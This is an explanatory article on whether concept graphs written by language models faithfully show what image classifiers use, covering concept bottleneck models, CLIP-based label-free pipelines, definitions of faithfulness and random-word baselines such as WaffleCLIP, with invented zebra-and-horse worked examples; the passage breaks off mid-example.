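# Do Concept Graphs Written by Language Models Show What a Vision Model Actually Uses?

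## What is a concept graph written by a language model, and how is it attached to a vision model?

A concept graph is a set of named visual properties linked to the classes that an image classifier can recognize. For example, "black and white stripes" might link to "zebra" and "a saddle" to "horse". Since about 2022, researchers have generated these graphs by prompting a large language model with the class names. They then offer the graph as an explanation of an existing classifier or build a new classifier around it. The language model and the classifier are separate systems trained on different data, so a sensible list of zebra features may not match what the classifier detects in a photograph.

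### Backbone and decision layer

Most image classifiers have two parts, a backbone and a decision layer. The backbone turns an image's pixels into a fixed-length list of numbers, called activations. ResNet-50, a standard backbone, produces 2,048 of them for each image. The decision layer turns the activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. This layer is usually linear, which means that for each class it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. If *f(x)* is the vector of activations for image *x*, the class scores are *W f(x) + b*, where *W* is the table of weights and *b* holds the constant for each class.

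Training adjusts these numbers until the right class tends to score highest. It doesn't name any of the activations, so a person can learn very little from reading all 2,048 values. Concepts are meant to provide a readable vocabulary. A concept is a named visual property, part or context, such as "striped", "hooves" or "a savanna". A concept score is a system's numerical rating of how strongly an image shows that concept.

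The most common links in a concept graph run from a concept to a class, and many published graphs contain no other kind. Other links connect a part or a subtype to a whole. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for instance, places the classes at the tips of a tree, prompts a language model for the concepts of each class, and gathers those concepts at the branching points above. The LVX method also has a language model write a tree of visual attributes. Links can also connect two concepts when the answer to a question about one is relevant to the other.

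In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) prompted a language model for concepts and the links between them, for use in text classification. The prompt asks for 30 to 100 yes-or-no concepts, ordered so that each one comes after everything it depends on. Each line of the reply gives an index, a name, a short definition and a "depends_on" field, which lists the earlier concepts whose value would change the judgment. For restaurant reviews, an overall impression might depend on separate verdicts about the food and the service. Yu and Zhao then kept a link only if the two concepts remained statistically dependent once the text was known, which removed 28 to 40 percent of the candidate links, depending on the dataset. The concept values in this test came from the same language model, so even the remaining links rest on its judgment alone.

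### From hand-labeled concepts to language models

Most of these graphs belong to classifiers that go back to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first computes concept scores from the image and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues wrote this as *f(g(x))*, where *g* maps the image to concept scores and *f*, which is the decision step and not the backbone, maps the scores to a prediction. The idea was older, but ordinary neural networks had overtaken it in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived it and tested it on knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape.

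The design lets people correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact of the image, she can correct that score and watch the predicted severity change. The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate on the birds, misclassifying 19.9 percent of test images against 17.5 percent for a standard network. The larger drawback was labor, because people had to label the concepts shown in each training example.

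*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed the hand labeling at about the same time. In both, the language model GPT-3 lists the concepts and a vision-language model supplies the scores. The overall architecture has changed little since. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) still describes a CBM as a backbone, a layer that computes concepts from the backbone's activations, and a final classifier that is often linear and sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero.

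### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

Both projects use the vision-language model CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length, so a photograph and a phrase become points in one shared space.

Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image with every text, about a billion combinations. Training pushed up the similarity of the combinations that really belonged together and pushed down the rest. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

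cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To score a concept, one encodes the phrase "black and white stripes" and the photograph, then takes the cosine of the two vectors. The score is not the probability that stripes are present. Oikarinen and colleagues discarded a phrase when the average of its five highest scores in a dataset fell below a cut-off between 0.25 and 0.28, so a score of 0.3 can indicate a good match.

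### The label-free pipeline, from prompt to prediction

The pipeline of Oikarinen and colleagues can start from any backbone. Suppose the task is to tell zebras from horses, and the backbone is a ResNet-50.

The first step is to collect phrases from GPT-3, using three prompts for each class. The first is "List the most important features for recognizing something as a", followed by the class name. The other two are for things commonly seen around the object and broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt starts with two worked examples to fix the format. In the features prompt, these are a goldfish ("bright orange color", "a small mouth") and a beer glass ("a sturdy base", "a handle"). For a scuba diver, GPT-3 returned a person with a mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. Because the output varies from run to run, Oikarinen and colleagues ran each prompt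 twice and merged the replies. Even so, repeating the whole procedure for ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, left 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and the two resulting models explained the same photographs with partly different concepts.

Suppose the replies for the zebra are "black and white stripes", "an upright mane", "hooves" and "a savanna", and the replies for the horse are "hooves", "a saddle", "a stable" and "a horse". All eight phrases go into one pool, which passes through five filters. The table shows what these filters did to a real list of 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

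| A concept goes if | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| its text is too similar to a class name (above 0.85) | "a horse", "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
| its text is too similar to another concept (above 0.9) | "the ocean", next to "the sea" | 154 |
| its five highest CLIP scores average below the cut-off | "legs", "a mechanic", "passengers" | 147 |
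| the backbone cannot reproduce its CLIP scores | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

Deleting "a horse" prevents the circular explanation that an image shows a horse because it shows a horse. Deleting "legs" is odder, since six of the ten classes are animals with legs. The filter is meant to remove things missing from the pictures, but it measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to images of such low resolution. In the zebra task, the filters remove "a horse" for the same reason as in CIFAR-10, the second "hooves" because it is a duplicate, and "a stable" because all the photographs happen to show open country.

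CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining phrase, producing a table with one row per image and one column per phrase. The method is called "label-free" because nobody labels anything by hand.

For each phrase, the pipeline then fits a projection from the backbone, a weighted sum of its activations that tracks the phrase's CLIP scores across the training images. Let *p* be the column of CLIP scores for "black and white stripes" and *q* the corresponding outputs of the weighted sum. The pipeline shifts and scales *p* and *q* to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and trains the weights to maximize the cosine between the results. Cubing makes the images with the most extreme scores count most. The fifth filter in the table drops any concept whose cosine on held-out images stays below 0.45. Suppose it drops "an upright mane", leaving four concepts.

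The classifier doesn't use CLIP after this step. The score called "black and white stripes" is a combination of ResNet activations that approximates CLIP's response to that phrase. Whether the score responds to stripes depends on how well CLIP's response tracked stripes and how well the projection copied that response.

The last step fits a new decision layer on top of the concept scores. Its training objective combines the usual classification error with a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the penalty so that 25 to 35 concepts per class kept a weight. On ImageNet, 34,550 of about 4.5 million possible weights survived. These surviving weights are the concept-to-class links that a reader of the finished model sees. For one photograph of a zebra, the finished model might look like this, with invented numbers:

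| Concept | CLIP score (training only) | Concept score from the backbone | Weight for zebra | Weight for horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black and white stripes | 0.29 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| hooves | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a savanna | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| a saddle | 0.18 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 2.2 for zebra and −1.9 for horse. Stripes contribute 1.8 of the zebra total, the savanna 0.3, and the missing saddle 0.1. Hooves contribute nothing because both zebras and horses have them. An intervention changes one score and recalculates the totals. Setting the stripes score to −1, a value that suits a plain brown horse, lowers zebra to −0.5 and raises horse to 0.5, so the prediction changes to horse. Oikarinen and colleagues did the same with an ImageNet photograph of a strainer that their model had mistaken for a poke bonnet,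 a kind of hat. Changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the prediction.

This procedure keeps little of the language model's graph beyond the phrases, because the links are learned from the training data. For example, GPT-3 linked hooves to both animals, but the fitted layer links them to neither. The resulting graph is also flat, which *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tries to fix by adding levels of abstraction.

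### Three uses of the graph

A concept graph can explain an already trained classifier without changing it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) builds its vocabulary with the language model gpt-4o-mini, which must return exactly 25 concepts for each ImageNet class. Each concept must describe something visible in two or three lowercase words, without using the class name or an obvious synonym. The paper then filters the concepts by their wording and with CLIP. A wrong concept in the graph doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so the classifier's accuracy can't be used to detect the error.

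In the second use, the graph becomes a bottleneck, as in the zebra example, and a new classifier has to compute its answer from the concept scores. This makes the concepts part of the computation, but it also changes which model the graph describes. The label-free pipeline keeps the backbone but replaces the original decision layer, and accuracy on ImageNet drops from 76.1 to 72.0 percent. The new layer's weights show how the new classifier combines its concept scores, but not how the original decision layer used the same activations.

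Bottleneck models also differ in how much they take from the language model's links. Yang and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone and CLIP's similarity as the concept score, with no projection to fit. They started each concept-to-class weight at 1 if GPT-3 had produced the concept for that class and at 0 otherwise, and training could then change it. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the links to set the training labels. An image is labeled with a concept only if its CLIP score for that concept passes a threshold and the concept is on the list for the image's class. A photo of a horse in a striped blanket would therefore not be labeled with stripes unless the list for "horse" included them.

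The third use fixes some links in advance to shape how the new classifier reaches its predictions. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) have a language model label each concept as a critical feature of a class, occasionally present, or unrelated. If it labels a concept unrelated, the system caps the concept's score for that class at zero, so the concept can never count as evidence for the class. The tree in *Concept Flow Models* also fixes a structure in advance. Other systems use a language model for the concepts but set the links by rule, as Lin, Zhang and Lu (2025) do in *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model*. When links are fixed, the graph and the classifier's connections agree partly by design, so finding the same links in the finished model is no evidence that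 the backbone's features require them.

### What the language model sees

In the original pipelines, the language model never sees an image from the task. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call such concept sets "top-down" because they are defined before training, either from expert knowledge or by a language model given only the class names. The list for "zebra" would then be the same for every backbone and whether the training photographs came from a zoo or a savanna. Class names can also be ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues first prompted GPT-3 about the flower called bird of paradise, it returned facts about birds, and they had to adjust the prompt.

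By 2026 several systems were using images to help propose concepts. Zhao and colleagues send GPT-4o the class name and a few example photographs, usually chosen to be as different from one another as possible. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), a language model lists about ten general features of the class, and a vision-language model that also receives the image lists details visible in it. Jiang and colleagues have a language model propose concepts and a trial classifier score them on a small set of images. The program then deletes redundant concepts and requests new ones for classes the classifier still cannot identify.

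Some prompts still give the language model only names and no images, such as the 25-concept prompt in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026). Even with photographs in the prompt, the language model has no access to the classifier. GPT-4o can check that the zebras in the examples have stripes, but it receives none of the classifier's 2,048 activations or its weights. Methods that extract concepts from the vision model itself start from this information.

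## What would it mean for such a graph to be faithful?

A language model with no access to a classifier can still describe it correctly by guessing. Checking the description is harder, because researchers mean several different things by "correct", and a graph can meet one definition but not another.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. "Black and white stripes" is a plausible reason for the answer "zebra" even if the classifier doesn't use stripes. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

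People can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because they can only compare an explanation with what they already believe about the object being classified. Comparing it with an expert's list of correct reasons has the same flaw. If a classifier mistakes a horse for a zebra because the horse is standing in tall grass, the faithful explanation is "grass", but a zoologist would mark it wrong.

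Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation by how much it helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

A plausible explanation can mislead even experts. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation that left both out and cited factors such as previous jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's real rules.

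### Four claims about one concept

Someone who puts "stripes" into a graph for zebras may be claiming up to four things:

- Presence: the image shows stripes.
- Decodability: the backbone's activations reveal whether the image shows stripes.
- Use: the decision layer's zebra score depends on stripes.
- Links: stripes combine with the other concepts in the way the graph shows.

None of these guarantees the next. Consider an invented classifier whose backbone produces only three activations, for stripes, grass and mane. Each is 1 if the photograph shows the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The decision layer computes

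zebra score = 1 × stripes + 2 × grass + 0 × mane

A language model's graph for "zebra" contains stripes and mane. For a photograph with all three features, the score is 3, and removing one feature at a time has these effects:

| Feature removed | In the graph? | New score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mane | yes | 3 | 0 |
| stripes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| grass | no | 1 | 2 |

The mane can be decoded perfectly from the third activation, but the decision layer does not use it. Grass supplies two thirds of the score but is missing from the graph.

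Even whether a concept is present can be hard to settle, because a graph describes a class and a photograph shows one animal. Zebras have manes, but a photograph of a zebra's hindquarters doesn't show one. The standard bird dataset has this problem because Koh and colleagues set its concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these class-wide labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the two agreed on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, and some from body parts that are out of view.

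A statement can also be false of the image but true of the decision. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls being true of the image perceptual faithfulness and being true of the decision behavioral faithfulness. In one of its examples, a model reasons that a bicycle is yellow and answers "yellow", when the yellow object is a bus nearby, so the reasoning matches the answer but not the image. The mane in the invented classifier is the reverse case, because it is in the image but doesn't affect the answer.

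### From present to decodable

A feature can be visible in an image and still be impossible to recover from the activations. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove this with a quantity *M* that has mean 0 and variance 1. One can think of *M* as the angle of an animal's head, positive when it turns left and negative when it turns right. Suppose the backbone keeps only *M*². Any prediction *g*(*M*²) is then the same for *M* and −*M*, so it can't correlate with *M*, and its expected squared error is

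E[(*g*(*M*²) − *M*)²] = E[*g*(*M*²)²] + E[*M*²] ≥ 1

The best prediction is always 0, which requires no activation. The backbone still has some information about the head, namely how far it turns. Su and Zhang call this encoding and distinguish it from decodability, which requires that some readout recover the quantity to within a set error.

### From decodable to used

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it doesn't show that the probed model depends on it.

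A probe can succeed even when the model cannot be using the property it detects. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested an untrained version of the image model DINOv3, with random weights. A linear probe still explained 41 percent of the variation in where people stood in a scene, and a better-tuned one explained 66 percent, although results were much worse for small animals. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes on text models were similarly accurate whether or not the model's training task required the property.

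Trained image classifiers show the same gap. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of land birds pasted onto land backgrounds and water birds pasted onto water backgrounds. The classifier was right 38.4 percent of the time on its worst group of test pictures, but it reached 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. Its backbone had learned to tell the birds apart, but the background often outweighed the bird. They also found that the class scores for a picture roughly equal the scores for the bird alone plus those for the background alone, much like the sum of stripes and grass above. A graph of beaks and feathers would pass a decodability test on this classifier but leave out the background, which was the main cause of its errors.

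Their more extreme case uses images made of two stacked pictures, such as a digit above a coat or a dress. During training, the digit always matched the correct class. The resulting network scored 0 percent on its worst group of test images, in which the two halves disagreed. Yet a new linear classifier trained on the network's features identified the lower picture with high accuracy in two of the three datasets.

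Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing something and watching the output. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, with a robot-control model that takes camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe recovered how much of a task remained, explaining 95 percent of the variation. But when they changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction and kept the images, the probe's estimate barely changed, so it probably depended on the scene rather than the instructed task. They then shifted the activations so that the probe would register 20 percent more progress. The shift disappeared in later layers, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from further along in the task. This doesn't prove that the model ignores progress, since it may represent progress in a direction that the probe didn't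 find.

### From used to linked as drawn

Suppose the zebra graph also has an arrow from grass to stripes, meaning that stripes count only when there is grass. The invented classifier uses both concepts, but the arrow is wrong because stripes add 1 to the score with or without grass. A linear decision layer adds its inputs, so the effect of one can't depend on another.

A graph can also be correct about the world and wrong about the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling and arthritis. Causing a knee to swell would not give the patient arthritis, so a medical graph should have no arrow from swelling to arthritis. A classifier may still use swelling to predict arthritis, in which case a graph of the classifier would need that arrow.

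### Why matching outputs is not enough

A common way to check an explanation is to turn it into a surrogate, a simpler model meant to reproduce the classifier's outputs. This check can fail completely in the zebra example. Suppose that grass appears exactly when stripes do in every available photograph, because all the zebras are on grassland and all the horses are in stables. Then stripes = grass, and the zebra score is always 3 × stripes. A surrogate that uses only stripes, with a weight of 3, fits every image perfectly.

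Suppose a classifier computes its zebra score as 1 × stripes + 2 × grass, and stripes and grass always appear together in the photographs. A surrogate that computes 3 × stripes gives the same score on every photograph. So does 3 × grass, or any other combination *a* × stripes + *b* × grass with *a* + *b* = 3. Because infinitely many weights fit, more photographs of the same kind can't identify the true ones. That requires images with one feature but not the other, which can be made, for example, by editing the grass out of a zebra photograph. The classifier then gives 1, while the surrogate gives 3. For a plain horse moved onto grass, the classifier gives 2 and the surrogate gives 0.

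Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model's output on every input and still mislead people about which features the model uses. This can happen when the features in the explanation carry enough information to reconstruct the ones it omits. In their bail experiment, the explanation left out features that the classifier used.

The opposite error is to name a feature that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race in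 the data. Her point is about what the fitted model can establish, since the inner workings of COMPAS are secret.

### What a bottleneck settles and what it leaves open

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the problem. Its decision layer receives only the concept scores, so the concept-to-class links are true by construction. If "stripes" has a weight of 3 for zebra, changing the stripes score from 1 to 0 lowers the zebra score by 3.

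The doubt moves to what the score encodes. Suppose a new bottleneck computes its stripes score from the old activations as *u* × stripes + *v* × grass. In the photographs where stripes and grass always coincide, any *u* and *v* that add up to 1 give a perfect stripes score. A fitting method that prefers small weights would choose 0.5 for each. With a weight of 3 on this score, the model computes

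zebra score = 3 × (0.5 × stripes + 0.5 × grass) = 1.5 × stripes + 1.5 × grass

Half of the zebra score now comes from grass, which is mislabeled "stripes". The stripes score is linked to the class, but a reader would be wrong to infer that stripes themselves are.

Koh and colleagues recognized this condition in the original design, noting that correcting a concept score is meaningful only if the model's scores line up with the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues explain how a correction can go wrong. If the score for "curved beak" actually depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the picture, the decision layer learns to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then supplies a number that means something different from what the layer learned. The guarantee about links also holds only if the decision layer receives nothing besides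 the scores. Concept embedding models, a variant, pass it extra vectors, and Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct those models' predictions from the scores alone.

Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness applies to bottlenecks. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, hold that it doesn't, because bottlenecks are explainable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Kumar and Ahuja's view is reasonable for the weights between scores and classes, but it doesn't cover the names of the scores, which make the model readable.

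### Four meanings of "faithful"

Papers use "faithful" in at least four senses, and each is a test of a different part of what a graph might express. The last column applies each sense to the explanation "zebra score = 3 × stripes", using the photographs in which stripes and grass always appear together.

| Sense of "faithful" | Claim it tests | Verdict on "3 × stripes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the model's outputs | use, indirectly | passes |
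| Names what the output causally depends on | use, and links if concepts change in combination | fails: removing stripes costs 1, not 3 |
| Has accurate concept scores on the task's own images | decodability, judged against presence | passes, even if the score is half grass |
| Stays the same under small perturbations | none directly | passes |

Kumar and Ahuja adopt the first sense. They define unfaithfulness as the total of *d*(*φ*(*X*), *s*(*E*(*X*))) over all possible images, where *φ*(*X*) is the model's output for an image *X*, *E*(*X*) is the explanation, *s* is the surrogate and *d* is a measure of difference. They want *s* to be simple, because it stands for the arithmetic a reader does mentally, and to include the stated importance of each concept. When they kept the right concepts but made their importances random, an earlier measure that ignored importance still gave a perfect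 score, while agreement with the model's top answer under their own surrogate fell to 76.7 percent. Over all possible images, "3 × stripes" would fail too. In practice the total is taken over a test set, and the error won't show up if stripes and grass always occur together in that set.

The causal sense is the one Su and Zhang give to "use". A classifier *f* uses *M* if its output for an observation *O* changes when someone sets *M* to a different value:

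P(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₁)) ≠ P(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₂)) for some *m*₁ and *m*₂

The "do" means setting the value rather than picking images that already have it. Comparing existing photographs with and without stripes gives a difference of 3 because the grass also changes, while setting only the stripes gives a difference of 1.

Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that delete concepts because it is often unclear how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and because the altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on, which makes its response hard to interpret. These are reasons to design the intervention carefully, but output matching still can't show which of two concepts the model uses when they always occur together in the data.

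Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the word to concept scores. Their Definition 1 calls a projection *π* from the backbone *f* faithful if it minimizes

E[*L*(*π*(*f*(*x*)), *c*)]

where *x* is an image from the task itself, *c* its true concepts and *L* a penalty for errors. The reference to the task's own images matters. In one test, projections trained on abstract patterns were 98 percent accurate on such patterns and 77 percent accurate on the task's images. A classifier trained on top of these scores still got every answer right, while one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes got 21 percent.

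The definition is weaker than it appears because it requires only the best available projection. If the backbone retains little information about a concept, the best projection can satisfy the definition and still often be wrong. The half-grass stripes score also satisfies the definition, since that score makes no errors on photographs where stripes and grass occur together.

*Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats faithfulness mainly as stability. It starts from a label-free bottleneck model and defines a faithful replacement by four conditions. The replacement's highest-scoring concepts must largely overlap with the original's, and must stay largely the same when noise is added to the scores. Its predictions must be close to the original's and withstand noise. In the paper's example, slight perturbations changed a model's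 answer for a photograph from "operating room" to "clean room" and brought "a semiconductor plant" into the explanation. But the replacement is compared only with the original bottleneck, so if the original's stripes score tracks grass, the replacement's can too while meeting all four conditions.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. They argue against a strict yes-or-no standard because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

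The choice of scale then matters. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which evaluates language models' explanations of their own answers, scores an explanation by the share of its concepts that matter to the prediction, so two out of three gives 0.67. On that scale, the graph with stripes and mane gets 0.5. Deleting "mane" would raise the score to 1, although grass would still be missing. A test that removes everything except the graph's concepts does reveal the omission, because the zebra score falls from 3 to 1. In the same test on a photograph of a zebra on bare ground, the score does not drop, because it starts at 1 and comes entirely from stripes.

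## Does good accuracy show that the model uses the named concepts?

Papers on concept bottlenecks usually report how often the new classifier predicts the right class, and readers can easily take high accuracy as support for the explanation. The decision layer receives only the concept scores, so if it gets most answers right, the scores must contain the information that separates the classes. Because the scores have names such as "stripes" and "a saddle", readers may then conclude that the classifier separates zebras from horses by stripes and saddles.

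Only the last step is doubtful, because it assumes that the useful information in a score is what the score's name describes. Researchers can test this by replacing the names with nonsense and keeping the rest of the system the same. If accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, it should fall sharply.

### Descriptions made of random words

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, ran this test on a simple system that has no trained decision layer. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the phrase "A photo of a waffle", and the same phrase for every other class, and choosing the closest match. An earlier method, DCLIP, added descriptions written by GPT-3, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". Each class has a set of such prompts, *D*, and its score for an image *x* is the average similarity:

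score = (1/|*D*|) × Σ cos(*x*, *d*), summed over the prompts *d* in *D*

In WaffleCLIP, Roth and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", using 30 per class. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of bird, food and satellite images.

| What follows the class name | Average accuracy (%) |
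|---|---|
| nothing | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of that class | 58.56 |
| one random handful of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| random words and characters | 58.57 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of some other class | 55.03 |

Random text produced the whole gain in accuracy that GPT-3's descriptions gave over the class name alone. With two other versions of CLIP, random text scored 0.2 and 0.6 points below the descriptions but still above the class name alone.

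Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Every prompt for the waffle class contains the word "waffle", and the text added to each one shifts its vector slightly. The average over many shifted versions is a steadier estimate of what CLIP associates with waffles than any single prompt. They also tried scoring each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. If the descriptions helped because of their meaning, this should have worked well. But accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05 to 54.74 percent, slightly below CLIP with no descriptions.

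GPT-3 sometimes described the wrong thing. In examples from *Waffling around for Performance*, it described the Airbus A300 as a camera with "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", and the Tornado fighter jet as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud". Accuracy on the aircraft dataset still rose from 24.99 to 26.94 percent when Roth and colleagues added GPT-3's descriptions.

The last row of the table shows that the meaning of the text has some effect. CLIP did worse when each class was given another class's descriptions than when it had no descriptions. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 43.29 to 33.63 percent. On the 200 bird species, a species' own description helped no more than a different bird's, and accuracy went from 52.47 to 52.52 percent.

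GPT-3 helped more when Roth and colleagues asked it what all the classes in a dataset have in common. They added the answer to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", which helps CLIP with ambiguous names, such as "boxer" in a dataset of pets. On satellite images, adding "land use" to the class names raised accuracy from 40.78 to 48.86 percent. When prompts already included these broad terms, adding GPT-3's detailed descriptions to the random words raised average accuracy from 59.47 to 60.21 percent. The detailed descriptions therefore help a little, but much less than one would expect if CLIP were checking them against the picture.

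### When the meaning of a description helps

WaffleCLIP leaves the class name in every prompt, which makes it hard to tell how much the descriptions would help on their own. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025) removed the class name from all prompts but one. The prompts for apple pie might include "An image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". Because only one prompt contains the class name, random text can't help by producing extra variants of it.

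They also changed how a class gets its descriptions. For each photograph, CLIP first uses the class names to shortlist likely classes. The method then searches a pool for descriptions that distinguish each candidate from the others, using CLIP's similarity scores on a few sample images of each class. For example, "sailing through the air" can separate an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" fits both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

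| Descriptions used | Birds | Satellite images | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, class name only | 51.7 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3's own list for each class | 51.8 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 63.0 |
| five per class, selected from GPT-3's lists | 53.8 | 49.9 | 47.2 | 66.4 |
| five per class, selected from a random pool | 52.3 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 66.1 |

GPT-3's own lists added almost nothing except on satellite images. Selected descriptions helped on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues conclude that classification benefits from the meaning of descriptions "if the descriptions are correctly selected".

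The last row of their results limits that conclusion. On flowers, selecting from a random pool gave nearly the same accuracy as selecting from GPT-3's descriptions, so most of the gain came from the selection. On satellite images, the random pool gave no gain, so the content of the descriptions evidently mattered there.

Ma and colleagues also dropped the class name from the final scoring. On birds, accuracy was then 3.5 percent with a language model's lists, 0.4 percent with random lists and 41.5 percent with selected descriptions. The last figure is inflated because the method had already used the class names to narrow the choice to three species. The random lists apparently had no such shortlist, since they did about as well as a blind guess among all 200 species. Even so, 3.5 percent is very low for lists meant to describe what distinguishes each bird. A language model alone didn't find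 the descriptions that CLIP could use, and finding them required measuring CLIP's responses to images.

### Random words in a trained bottleneck

Unlike these systems, a concept bottleneck has a trained decision layer and can leave out the class name, so averaging over variants of the name can't explain its accuracy. Random words also work in a concept bottleneck, but for a different reason.

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to score how well phrases matched bird photographs, then trained a linear layer on the scores. The phrases were either attributes written by GPT-3 or random strings of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the two kinds gave equal accuracy. Halving the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64 the random phrases did far worse.

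The number 512 is also the length of the vectors this version of CLIP produces. Yan and colleagues suspect that the text vectors of random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions. Measuring a photograph's vector along 512 perpendicular directions keeps all its information, just as three perpendicular measurements fix a point in a room. To check this explanation, they tried similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random words when there were many phrases, because their directions overlap, but better when there were few.

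### Recovering the activations from random concepts

The invented zebra classifier from earlier shows how a decision layer can use meaningless scores. Its zebra score is 1 × stripes + 2 × grass. Suppose a bottleneck mixes these two activations in arbitrary proportions and gives the mixtures arbitrary names:

pizza = 2 × stripes + 1 × grass

violin = 1 × stripes + 1 × grass

A decision layer trained on the two scores can learn the rule

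zebra score = 3 × violin − 1 × pizza

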